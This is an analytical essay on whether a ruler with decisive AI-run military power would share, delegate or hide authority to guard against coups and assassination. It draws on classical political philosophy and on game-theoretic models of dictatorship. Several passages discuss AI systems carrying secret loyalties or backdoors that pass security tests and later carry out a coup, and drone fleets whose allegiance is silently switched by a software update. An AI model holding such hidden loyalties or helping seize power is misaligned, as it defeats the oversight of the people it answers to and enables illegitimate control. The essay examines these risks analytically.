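# Would a Ruler with Decisive AI Power Share or Hide Authority to Guard Against Coups and Assassination?

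## The question and the terms it needs

A ruler depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders, and has no real power if nobody obeys. Much of the political science of dictatorship therefore concerns the people around the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik traces the main features of dictatorships to the problems of sharing power with allies and controlling the population outside the government.

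If machines run by artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work of soldiers and officials, one person might command more force than any army at home or abroad. It is not obvious whether such a ruler would still have to share power, or whether hiding who holds authority, through decoys, front men or a secret chain of command, would keep plotters and assassins away.

An army protects a ruler mainly against other armies, so superior force does not rule out a coup or an assassination. The emperor Nero commanded Rome's legions, but his bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, could replace him without killing him, just by abandoning him for a rival, as Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* An assassin may need only one weapon and a few minutes near the ruler.

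A *decisive ruler* is a person or very small group whose forces no domestic or foreign coalition could defeat in an open fight. The definition covers only open fighting, so a decisive ruler could still be betrayed or murdered. It also assumes that the forces obey. If a general in charge of the ruler's drones changes sides, the general probably takes the drones along, and the ruler is no longer decisive. A decisive ruler need not control everything. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government.

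### Three ways to distribute authority

A ruler who "spreads authority around" could be doing any of three things, and only one of them gives power away.

*Power-sharing* means giving others some control over decisions or force that the ruler cannot take back at will. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) requires that the ruler divide the spoils of office and shift enough power to the other side that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. Many apparent deals fail the second condition. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich Gulf states, citizens get lucrative public jobs in return for staying out of political organisation, but the jobs give them no means of holding the ruler to the bargain. A rebel group allowed to keep its weapons after a peace settlement does have such a means.

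The weapons matter because of what political scientists call a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later gain by breaking it. Armed partners can punish the ruler for breaking a promise, so they have some reason to believe the ruler will keep it. They can also use their weapons to overthrow the ruler, which is why Meng and colleagues call this kind of power-sharing a double-edged sword.

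*Delegation* means letting others act under authority that the ruler can withdraw at any time. A governor whom the ruler can dismiss at will is a delegate, however large the province. An AI system that runs a ministry is also a delegate if the ruler can switch it off or retrain it. Meng and colleagues write of "delegating" control of the policy agenda to a legislature, but they mean cases where the ruler must exert effort to get it back, which makes it power-sharing rather than delegation.

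The remaining option is *counterbalancing*, in which a ruler keeps separate armed bodies that check one another. It is one form of *coup-proofing*, which covers any measure that makes a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. Gunitsky describes foreign guards as the oldest such device. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, for a foreign battalion to suppress revolts at home. A ruler can keep several security services without sharing power with any of them, but if one grows too strong to dismiss, the ruler has unintentionally begun to share power with it.

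### Three things a ruler can hide

A ruler can hide his or her location even when everybody knows who rules. For example, if two identical motorcades leave the palace, an attacker does not know which one to follow. The one without the ruler is a *decoy*, meaning a person, place or image that draws attackers away from the ruler but has no authority.

Hiding *who* rules requires a *proxy*, someone who openly holds or uses authority on behalf of a ruler in the background. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, an official Oversight Council directs American AI development by 2035, but the executives of two companies steer the council from behind the scenes. Their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information the other members receive. The executives could seize the council openly but see no need to. This is a slightly unusual case of rule by proxy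 because the other members do not seem to know they are acting as proxies.

A ruler can also hide *which orders are valid*. Outsiders may know who the ruler is and where they live but not whose command the troops will follow when two commands conflict. With AI, this could be done through a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent master. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes military robots with secret loyalties that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

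These measures protect against different people. A second motorcade may confuse a sniper, but not a defence minister who knows which car the ruler is in.

### Coup, assassination, revolt and foreign attack

The standard definition of a coup comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), whose dataset they still update. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 Soviet attempt counts as a failure because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

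| Threat | Who must act | How many must cooperate | What success gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Officers or officials inside the state | A small group, plus enough of the armed forces to join in or stand aside | Control of the government, at least for a time |
| Assassination | Anyone who can reach the ruler | As few as one | The ruler's death, with no claim to the office |
| Popular revolt | Large numbers of people outside the government | Thousands or more, and usually soldiers who will not shoot | The ruler's departure, with the succession open |
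| Foreign attack | Another state's forces | An army for conquest, far fewer for a killing | Anything from a dead ruler to an occupied country |

Whether an event counts as a coup depends more on who acts than on whether the ruler dies. Powell and Thyne treat the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 as part of a coup because it came from a conspiracy within the state. They leave out the killing of the Rwandan president Juvénal Habyarimana in 1994, which they attribute to people outside the government. Syngman Rhee's resignation in South Korea in 1960 was not a coup either, because it followed protests and nobody inside the government tried to seize power. A case can still count if foreigners helped, as long as local people overthrew the ruler. Iran in 1953 therefore counts despite the CIA's part in it. The fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

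Foreign states can also target the ruler alone, as in the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Killing or capturing a leader to disable the organisation or state is called *decapitation*.

The hard part of a coup is getting enough people to cooperate. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried one in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Rank also matters. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) distinguishes coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by officers of the lower and middle ranks. A ruler who buys off the generals may still face a coup from below.

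By definition, a ruler with decisive AI power has no reason to fear conquest or defeat by armed rebels. Coups and assassinations are still threats, and as long as the soldiers are human, a revolt can still succeed if they refuse to fire.

### Three stages of automation

How much a ruler has to fear from subordinates depends on how many of them are left.

In the *assistance stage*, AI helps human officials. Software sifts messages and flags suspects, but a police officer still has to knock on the door. This is the last-mile problem described in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026). AI gives autocrats new powers of surveillance, but the people who carry out the coercion can still shirk, defect or disobey.

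In the *maintainer stage*, AI has replaced most officials and soldiers but still needs people to build, repair and retrain it. Gunitsky and his co-author, Bruce Schneier, call these people *digital praetorians*. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they could delay a warning by a few hours or let a camera feed degrade at a bad moment without anyone in the palace noticing. They may not be the ruler's subjects, since most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it from abroad.

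Estimates of how many human maintainers AI would need differ widely. When the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they could not agree even on the order of magnitude. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered everywhere and each has some small job that a robot cannot do.

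The kind of people who maintain the AI probably matters to a ruler as much as their number. Cotra and Lee discuss unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. A million such workers might have less leverage than a dozen engineers who alone know how to retrain the system, although the workers could strike.

In *full automation*, AI does all the work, including its own upkeep. Cotra defined a strict version of this in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her "self-sufficient" AI population could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died, so it would have to mine the quartz, etch the chips and keep the power stations running. A ruler could manage with a little less, since the machines would only have to sustain the ruler's force, not multiply. Forethought argues that even dictators rely on others today and that advanced AI could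 end this reliance. The ruler would still rely on the AI, however. Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king has himself extended by machinery into every corner of his capital, so that no one is left to betray him, but his own dreams conspire against him when he falls asleep.

The border between the maintainer stage and full automation will be blurry. A later post in Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring it by how much output falls when the humans leave. "Adequacy" is the point where the loss first drops below 100%, so the machines can barely keep production going alone. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left.

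Adequacy would not be enough for a decisive ruler, because some coalition could probably beat a state that can barely function without its people. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last few humans are. During that period, a ruler would not know whom it was safe to offend.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Governments are in the assistance stage, though some plan to go further. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

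Trials of AI on office work are the closest thing to a test of such plans. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular tasks of their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. A ministry could give systems like these a good deal of work, but it would still need people to check and finish it.

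AI is further behind in physical work. Newman (2026) observes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all visible AI progress is in knowledge work, while physical applications are mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos. Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Most humanoids today are research machines, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers.

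No one knows how long full automation will take, and forecasts differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will probably arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives. They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee points to hands, durability and repair costs. Lee also cites self-driving cars, which took much longer to spread than their early performance suggested.

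### What the evidence can show

No decisive ruler with AI-based forces has ever existed, so every conclusion about one is an inference from something else.

Philosophers can ask whether rule by force alone is coherent, and their arguments do not depend on any particular technology. Formal models can show what a self-interested ruler would do under stated assumptions. Those assumptions usually include a human challenger with some means of threatening the ruler, which full automation might take away.

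Statistics on how rulers fell cover only rulers who depended on people, and they are incomplete. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Their data therefore omit any conspiracy that a ruler's precautions stopped at the planning stage, which makes it hard to tell how well precautions work. Histories of rulers who hid have a similar weakness, since historians are least likely to have found the best-kept secrets.

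Present government use of AI is evidence of what rulers are willing to hand over to machines, but only for the assistance stage. Under full automation, the remaining problem would be whether the machines obey. Experiments on the loyalty of AI systems come closest to addressing that problem, but researchers can run them only on the models they have. Researchers can study full automation as a whole only through scenarios. A good scenario can reveal a step nobody had considered, but it can't be used to determine how likely that step is.

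## Philosophers on whether anyone can rule by force alone

Philosophers have doubted since antiquity that anyone could rule by force alone, mostly because one person is too weak to coerce a country without willing helpers and is easy to kill. Machines might replace the helpers but leave the ruler just as easy to kill, so the two reasons need to be considered separately.

### Borrowed hands

Étienne de La Boétie, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, asked how a single man could oppress a million. He was a French student of about eighteen at the time, probably in 1548. His argument runs like this:

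1. A tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like anybody else.
2. Everything else he uses against his subjects, such as the eyes of his spies and the arms of his soldiers, he borrows from those same subjects.
3. The subjects can stop lending, and stopping requires no fighting.
4. A tyrant whom nobody supports therefore falls, like a statue that has lost its pedestal.

La Boétie makes an exception for conquest. When a nation loses a war and has to serve a clique, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants, he sees nothing strange in its obedience, because people often have to give way to force. An army of machines would put a ruler's subjects in much the same position as a conquered people. The ruler's strength would no longer come from them, so they could not take it back by refusing to cooperate.

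La Boétie needs another explanation for why people keep lending their power to a tyrant who depends on them. Part of it is habit, since people who grow up under a tyrant take subjection for granted. The rest is that many people profit from tyranny. He writes that five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share the plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand run provinces and finances under the six hundred. Hundreds of thousands more have something to gain, so almost as many people benefit from tyranny as would want liberty.

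This chain makes the tyrant dependent on thousands of people, but it also gives them a reason to defend him. A ruler who replaced the six thousand with software would save their pay and have no treachery to fear from them, but would also lose six thousand supporters.

Two centuries later, Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, made a similar observation into a claim about every government:

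1. The governed far outnumber those who govern them, so force is always on the side of the governed.
2. A despot can use soldiers to drive unarmed subjects about like animals.
3. The soldiers have the weapons, so the despot cannot drive them in the same way and has to lead them by their opinion.
4. Every government therefore rests on opinion, at least the opinion of those who have the weapons.

Hume uses "opinion" to mean a belief that the government is useful and no worse than any other that people could easily set up, together with beliefs about who has a right to power and property.

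Hume argues that neither pay nor fear could get a government started, though soldiers might obey for either reason, whatever they believe about government. People expect rewards only from someone who already has authority or seems likely to get it. They also have little reason to fear one man's physical strength, which can hurt only those close by. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, so his power rests on their own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

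Hume shows that a ruler needs certain people to hold certain beliefs, but he doesn't show that the ruler needs their goodwill. Every guard in a palace might want the ruler dead and still obey, because each expects the others to obey and to punish anyone who doesn't. A government could therefore rest on opinion in Hume's sense even if nobody supported it.

Relying on opinion also limits what a ruler can order. Hume observes elsewhere that a sultan is master of any individual's life and fortune, but his subjects will not let him impose new taxes. A French king can tax as he pleases, but would find it dangerous to attack individuals' lives and fortunes. These limits are not power-sharing, and a despot's officials are only delegates. *Laws Not Men*, an article on Hume, quotes his remark that an unrestrained prince "delegates his full authority" to everyone he sets over the people.

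### When the hands are machines

In the assistance stage, both arguments stand, because people still carry out the coercion.

In the maintainer stage, the only people whose opinion matters are those who keep the machines running, the digital praetorians. Fear may work less well on them than on an army, because an engineer who can disable the system alone does not have to guess what the others will do. Soldiers do have to guess, since one who mutinies alone achieves nothing. The ruler can use machines to watch the engineers, but somebody has to maintain those machines too.

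Full automation removes a premise from each argument. If machines obey one person, that person can use force everywhere, and fear could support a government without opinion. La Boétie's subjects would have nothing left to withhold, not even the crops and goods he says they provide.

A defender of Hume can answer that people designed the machines, trained them and decided whose orders they would obey, and that the ruler depended on those people's opinion while they did so. This is a good reply, but I think it has limits.

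The Praetorian Guard had power over emperors because it could withdraw its support at any time. An engineer who has finished work on an AI system and left can't do that, except through a secret loyalty or backdoor in the system. The ruler would need to trust the right people only once, which is easier than keeping them content for life. If people must retrain the system every year, the ruler depends on them again each year, but then the system is not yet fully automated.

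The AI might also have something like opinions of its own, since it needs some way of deciding who is entitled to command it. A system that refused certain orders would limit a ruler much as custom limited Hume's sultan. But a ruler could try to retrain the system, which no sultan could do to his guards.

### Subjects who cannot act

In the fifth book of the *Politics*, Aristotle describes rulers who try to make their subjects' goodwill irrelevant. *Aristotle on the Preservation of Tyranny* (2021) notes the sharp contrast with the fourth book, where he ranks tyranny as the worst regime and admits he has little to say about it.

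Aristotle reasons that people overthrow a tyrant only once they trust one another, and that nobody attempts the impossible. A tyrant can therefore survive being hated by breaking his subjects' spirit, making them distrust one another and leaving them without the means to act. The traditional methods include killing outstanding people, banning clubs and keeping everyone poor and busy, which Aristotle says was the purpose of the pyramids. Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, sent eavesdroppers wherever people gathered.

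Automation strengthens this argument more than any other here. Software can already do much of the eavesdroppers' work. Under full automation, the subjects would be powerless from the start, so the ruler could let them be rich and idle without much risk.

Aristotle thought a tyrant should worry more about his friends than his subjects, because everyone wants to overthrow him but his friends have the power to do it. He also noticed that most men who seized a tyranny kept it, while those who inherited one lost it almost at once, because they lived in luxury and people came to despise them. The heir to an automated state might be similarly vulnerable, having inherited a machine that somebody else understands better.

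### Guards and favourites

Xenophon's *Hiero* is an imaginary conversation between the same Hiero and the poet Simonides, who assumes that tyrants enjoy themselves. Hiero says that he dreads crowds and solitude, and dreads being without guards as much as he dreads the guards. When Simonides remarks that soldiers on campaign post sentries and sleep well, Xenophon has Hiero explain why a despot cannot:

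1. A citizen army's sentries have the laws standing over them, and fear of punishment keeps them honest.
2. A despot's guards work for money.
3. A guard can get far more in a moment by killing the despot than from years of wages.
4. The despot therefore has to fear the people he hires to keep him safe.

Killing the people he suspects does not make Hiero feel safer. He fears the brave, the wise and the just, so he quietly kills them and then has to rely on people who are unjust, self-indulgent or slavish. Poddighe (2024), in *A Reading on Xenophon's Hiero*, connects Hiero's talk of war with regret for his lost status as a citizen. That reading fits the argument about guards, since citizens protect one another without pay, while a tyrant has to buy protection.

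The third premise does not apply to a robot guard, which has no use for money, but it does apply to anyone who can change the robot's instructions. In the maintainer stage there would be fewer such people, so a rival could offer each of them a much larger bribe. Under full automation there might be nobody left to bribe, and the ruler's safety would depend on whether the AI was faithful.

Machiavelli's *Discourses* extend the worry from guards to everyone close to the ruler. Only a few people can make open war on a prince, but anyone can conspire, and Machiavelli thinks more princes have lost their lives and states to conspiracies than to open war. Yet most conspiracies fail. An accomplice informs, talks carelessly, or gives the plot away by his behaviour. Before the attempt on Nero, a conspirator named Scaevinus made his will, had an old dagger sharpened and ordered bandages, and his freedman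 guessed the plot from these preparations. Other plotters lose their nerve. The men who meant to kill King Sitalces of Thrace went to the appointed place several times and left each time without acting.

Machiavelli argues that serious conspirators are always great men or close associates of the prince, because weak men can't reach him or offer accomplices much hope of reward. He concludes that a prince should fear people he has given too many favours more than people he has injured. Both may want to harm him, but the favourites have the opportunity. Sejanus, for example, plotted against Tiberius after Tiberius had given him great riches and honours.

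AI surveillance in the assistance stage would make conspiracy even harder, since it could pick up clues like those Scaevinus left. It could also create conspirators. Machiavelli tells how the emperor Caracalla asked a friend in Rome to find out who was aspiring to the throne. The friend wrote back naming Caracalla's prefect, Macrinus, but Macrinus saw the letter first and had the emperor killed to save himself. A minister who learns that the software has flagged him, rightly or wrongly, has the same reason to act quickly.

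Under full automation, a ruler would not need ministers and might keep a few people around only for company. These companions could still murder the ruler, but they would gain little, and would not take power, unless the machines then accepted one of them as the new master. An heir whom the machines already recognised could still take power this way, and Hiero complains that many tyrants have been killed by their own children.

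### The weakest can kill the strongest

Thomas Hobbes gave the most general version of the argument from bodily weakness in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*:

1. People differ so little in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger.
2. People with roughly equal abilities have roughly equal hopes, so when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies.
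3. Nobody can therefore rely on strength for safety, and the most reasonable defence is to master as many others as possible, until no power remains that is great enough to be a danger.

Hobbes is describing life without a government, and he uses the argument to show why people need one. A decisive ruler has followed Hobbes's advice about mastering others as far as possible. If the first premise is true, the ruler is still not completely safe, because every living person remains a possible danger.

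Machiavelli notes that a man who acts alone has no accomplice to betray him, and that even a poor man may get close enough to kill a prince. Pausanias killed Philip of Macedon in the middle of a thousand armed men. Princes are safe mainly because few people are willing to try, since nearly all who do die in the attempt. According to Aristotle, attackers who want revenge for an insult try to kill the ruler, while others try to take his office. Making the office impossible to seize therefore does not protect a ruler from people who only want revenge.

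Neither the assistance stage nor the maintainer stage changes any of this, and full automation would not change it by itself.

Hobbes takes for granted that people live within reach of one another, but a ruler served by machines might not. If machines cooked the ruler's food, treated the ruler's illnesses and guarded the door, no one would have to come near. A plotter would then need a weapon that worked from far away, or a way to turn the machines against the ruler. If the machines could reliably stop both, Hobbes's first premise would be false for the ruler.

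This ruler would be severely isolated. Hiero complains that he cannot go to festivals and has slaves for companions instead of friends, and this ruler would not even have the slaves. A small ruling group would have a further problem, because its members would presumably want to meet, and any of them could kill another.

Machiavelli noticed that seeing a ruler in person can frighten an assassin out of acting, so a ruler who stays out of sight also gives up some protection. The slave whom the people of Minturnae sent to kill the captive general Marius was so frightened by the man and his fame that he could not do it. Machiavelli thinks a prince in full pomp must be even more daunting. Hannah Arendt, however, thought that totalitarian rulers gained power from secrecy.

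### Need, prudence and right

Hume and La Boétie show that a ruler without machines needs some people to keep obeying, but not that the ruler has to share power with them. A ruler can depend on a thousand officials and still be able to dismiss any one of them. The ruler has to share power only with someone who cannot be replaced, such as the only engineer who can retrain the army. Under full automation, neither argument shows that the ruler needs any person's consent.

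Xenophon, Hobbes and Machiavelli establish danger, which is different from need. A ruler could be in danger from everybody while needing nobody.

Danger can still make it prudent to share power. Machiavelli thought it close to hopeless to conspire against two rulers at once, since the plotters must strike both at the same moment in different places, and a survivor will take revenge. The Pazzi conspirators killed Giuliano de' Medici in Florence, but his brother Lorenzo survived and they were ruined. Machiavelli allows one exception, Pelopidas, who freed Thebes from ten tyrants. A co-ruler can deter plotters because, unlike a decoy, a co-ruler can take over the government and punish them. But a co-ruler is also the kind of intimate whom Machiavelli tells princes to fear. Machines with orders to hunt down the killers might deter plotters just as well without adding a rival.

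Aristotle makes a broader case for restraint. King Theopompus of Sparta accepted new magistrates who limited the kings' power, and his wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited. He answered that the power he left would last longer. Aristotle argues that limited kings behave more moderately and their subjects envy them less. This gives a ruler much less reason to accept limits if his subjects cannot act on their envy.

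Whether the ruler would have any right to rule is a separate question. La Boétie holds that nobody can keep another person in servitude without wronging them, so a ruler with a perfectly obedient machine army would wrong every subject. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that people who submit to a conqueror for fear of death authorise everything the conqueror does. On that view, it would not matter whether the threat came from soldiers or machines.

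## Formal models of when a ruler must share power

Machiavelli and Aristotle both thought a ruler might be wise to accept limits, but neither offered a way to work out when. Economists and political scientists have tried to work this out with game theory. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews about a decade of this research.

A formal model specifies the players, what each knows and can do, and what each gets from every outcome. The modeller looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. If the algebra is right, the result follows from the assumptions, so most disagreement is about the assumptions. Nearly every model below assumes that no court can enforce a bargain with a dictator, and nearly every one assumes that the dictator cannot govern without help. AI might make the second assumption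 false.

### Taking a little more than the agreed share

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator and a ruling coalition who have agreed to share power. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The dictator can use the position to take more power than the agreement allows.
2. The allies see only part of what the dictator does, so they often cannot tell whether the dictator is cheating.
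3. They have no way to punish cheating except a coup. A coup may fail, so they will not attempt one at every suspicion.
4. Each grab that they let pass makes the dictator stronger, and the next coup less likely to succeed.
5. A dictator who gets away with it often enough becomes too strong to threaten.

Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and *established* once they cannot. The difference helps explain why some dictators last much longer than others.

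AI could make a dictator's early power grabs harder for his allies to notice. A dictator who raises a new palace regiment has to recruit, house and arm it, and the other generals will notice. Changing whose orders a drone fleet obeys might take only a software update, and even the fleet's commander might not know that it was secretly loyal to the dictator. AI might instead help the allies if they controlled the systems that audit the budget and the code.

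Allies can no longer remove an established dictator, but the dictator still relies on soldiers and officials to do the work, and so is not a decisive ruler.

### What a council can and cannot do

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik ask whether councils, parties and parliaments can help allies who are unsure what the ruler is doing. In their model, the ruler holds part of the country's power and many local notables hold the rest. Governing requires a fixed share of that power, greater than half, so the ruler recruits just enough notables to reach it and promises them part of the benefits of government. In a crisis there are no benefits to divide, but only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis. Allies who receive nothing therefore can't tell whether the ruler has nothing to give or is cheating them.

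Their only remedy is to back a challenger. Each ally has a slightly different impression of what the challenger would pay, and has to guess how many others will join. Boix and Svolik show that an ally should rebel if the challenger's offer is worth more than

share of allies needed × (punishment for a failed rebellion + pay from the ruler).

The formula comes from the choice facing an ally who is exactly undecided, and who therefore thinks every level of turnout is equally likely. If the rebellion needs half the allies to succeed, this ally expects it to fail half the time. Staying loyal then earns the ruler's pay half the time. Rebelling earns the challenger's offer whether or not the rebellion succeeds, but brings punishment half the time. The two choices are equally good when the offer is half the sum of the pay and the punishment.

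The more power a ruler holds, the larger the share of allies who must defect to form a government without the ruler. Suppose governing takes 60% of all power, and the ruler and the allies together hold exactly that. The other notables hold the remaining 40%, so they need another 20% from the allies to govern. Two in five allies must defect if the ruler holds 10% and the allies 50%, but all of them must defect if the ruler holds 40% and the allies 20%.

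The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each rebel loses 2 if a rebellion fails, allies whom the ruler has cheated get no pay, and the challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| Ruler's own power | Power of the allies the ruler needs | Share of allies who must defect | Chance that a rebellion against a cheating ruler succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
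| 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

A ruler with 40% still cannot govern alone, since that would take 60%. Between those two figures, the ruler needs allies, who can refuse to work but can no longer form a government under someone else. Boix and Svolik leave this range out of their analysis, but a ruler who gained strength gradually through AI would pass through it.

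A council lets the allies check what the ruler tells them about income. For the ruler with 20%, suppose the allies' cut is 40% and four years in five are good. Without a council, the allies consider rebelling whenever the ruler reports a crisis, so even an honest ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each year. A council removes that risk and makes honesty slightly more attractive. With a council, the ruler will keep the bargain if they value next year's income at least 63% as much as this year's, compared with 67% without one.

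But the council only supplies information. The ruler keeps the bargain for fear of a rebellion, so once a rebellion has no chance of succeeding, the allies can see the ruler cheat but can't do anything about it. A stronger ruler does have fewer allies to pay, and so gains less by cheating them, but this stops mattering when cheating carries no risk.

Boix and Svolik find this pattern in the Soviet Politburo. Until the purges of 1936–38, its members generally followed the rules on membership, agenda and voting. By then Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The formal rules hardly changed, but he now made the main decisions with four to eight people he chose himself, often late at night and without records. Between 1950 and 1952, as his health declined and he was away from Moscow more often, the rest of the group met about 40 times a year without him, with clear membership rules and agendas.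 This later period is better evidence than the purges because the leaders were much the same people and the main change was in Stalin's control over them, though it is still evidence from only one country.

The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* describes statistical work suggesting that parties and legislatures deter coups that merely replace the leader but have a negligible effect on coups that change the regime. This fits the model fairly well, since a council can reassure allies who want a fairer share but offers little to people who want a different system.

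### A court that can depose its maker

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler can even gain from a court with the power to bring the ruler down. A leader competing for power needs supporters, who want a reward after the victory. Once the leader has won, he or she is tempted to withhold it. Supporters will expect this of a leader who answers to nobody, so such a leader can recruit only limited support. A leader can make believable promises if the supporters sit together in a court and would all desert if the leader cheated one of them.

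Gehlbach and colleagues give a simplified version with two supporters. Here it is with invented numbers, and with the extra assumption that only people who help to the end get the final reward:

1. A ruler faces one challenge in each of two years. With both supporters' help the ruler is sure to survive, with one supporter's help the chance is 70%, and with no help the ruler falls.
2. Helping costs a supporter 8 a year. A supporter who helps in the second year gets 10 if the ruler survives. Two years of help cost 16, so each supporter needs to receive at least 6 more after the first year.
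3. Surviving both years is worth 15 to the ruler. Paying both supporters costs 12, which leaves 3.
4. Paying only one supporter, and losing the other's help, leaves 4.5 on average (70% of 15, minus 6). The ruler would therefore rather cheat one of them.
5. Both supporters foresee this, so neither helps in the first year, and the ruler falls.

Now suppose there is a court where each supporter can see what the other received. If the ruler cheats either one, both quit. Cheating no longer benefits the ruler, who therefore pays both and ends up with 3 instead of nothing.

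The court helps only a ruler whose chance of surviving with one supporter is between 60% and 80%. At 60% or less, losing a supporter is so dangerous that the ruler pays both even without the court. At 80% or more, even a supporter who works alone in the second year can expect a reward of at least 8, which covers the cost. Both supporters will therefore work that year however the ruler has treated them, so their threat to quit is not credible. The ruler then has no reason to pay anybody after the first year, so nobody has a reason to help in the first year.

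Boix and Svolik disagree with Myerson about what makes allies act together. They doubt that shared expectations decide whether people join something as dangerous as a rebellion, and give more weight to facts such as how power is distributed and how well the ruler pays. This dispute matters less for a ruler with decisive AI power and full automation, because both accounts assume that a ruler falls if enough supporters leave, and this ruler would not.

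### Loyal ministers and able ones

An enemy may bribe a minister to betray the ruler, which is worse for the ruler than losing the minister's help. In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) model how this risk affects whom a dictator hires as a minister, or vizier. They assume that a competent vizier is better at telling dangerous plotters from hopeless ones. The dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot, so the threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent when the plot is more likely to succeed.

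An invented example shows why an able minister is a risk to a ruler. A plotter offers a minister a bribe worth 30 if the plot succeeds. If it fails, a minister who took part loses 50. Half of all plots have an 80% chance of success and the other half a 20% chance. A dull minister cannot tell the two kinds apart, puts the chance at 50%, and stays loyal because betrayal would lose 10 on average. An able minister recognises the strong plots and joins them because betrayal then gains 14 on average.

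In their work on the *loyalty–competence trade-off*, Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, hire mediocre but loyal people. One of them described this work in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) as a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts.

Later models change the subordinate's options. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. Subordinates with good prospects elsewhere have less reason to be loyal. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model in progress in which the right-hand man can try to take the dictator's place.

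If software were both competent and loyal, a ruler would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty. The choice would be harder in the maintainer stage, because a ruler cannot safely hire incompetent engineers to retrain an army, and good engineers can probably find work abroad.

How much such people could demand depends on how many others could do their job. *Selectorate theory*, as Gehlbach and colleagues summarise it, offers a simple way to calculate this. A ruler needs a certain number of supporters from a larger pool of eligible people. A challenger needs the same number but may choose different people after winning, so a supporter who defects risks being replaced.

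Suppose a ruler needs 10 engineers and 1,000 people are qualified. An engineer who defects has a 1% chance of a place on the challenger's team, so the ruler can keep all ten loyal by paying them a total of 1% of the state's revenue. If only 12 people are qualified, the chance rises to 83%, and the ruler must pay out 83% of revenue.

### Enemies outside the palace

Rulers also have to decide whether to bring outside rivals into the government. Paine, in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma*, models a ruler who faces both a rival elite and the masses. Rivals may start a civil war if they are left out, but bringing them in makes them better placed to carry out a coup. Paine finds that four conditions affect the ruler's choice, whereas the standard view is that a strong outside threat compels the ruler to bring rivals in.

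Whether a ruler shares power depends partly on how well the ruler can guard against coups. The faction that took over Angola at independence could not risk letting its rivals into the government, and fought a civil war for decades instead. The decision also depends on whether the rivals already hold important posts. Nigeria's first government after independence put up with military officers from an ethnic minority it distrusted, because excluding them would probably have provoked a coup or rebellion.

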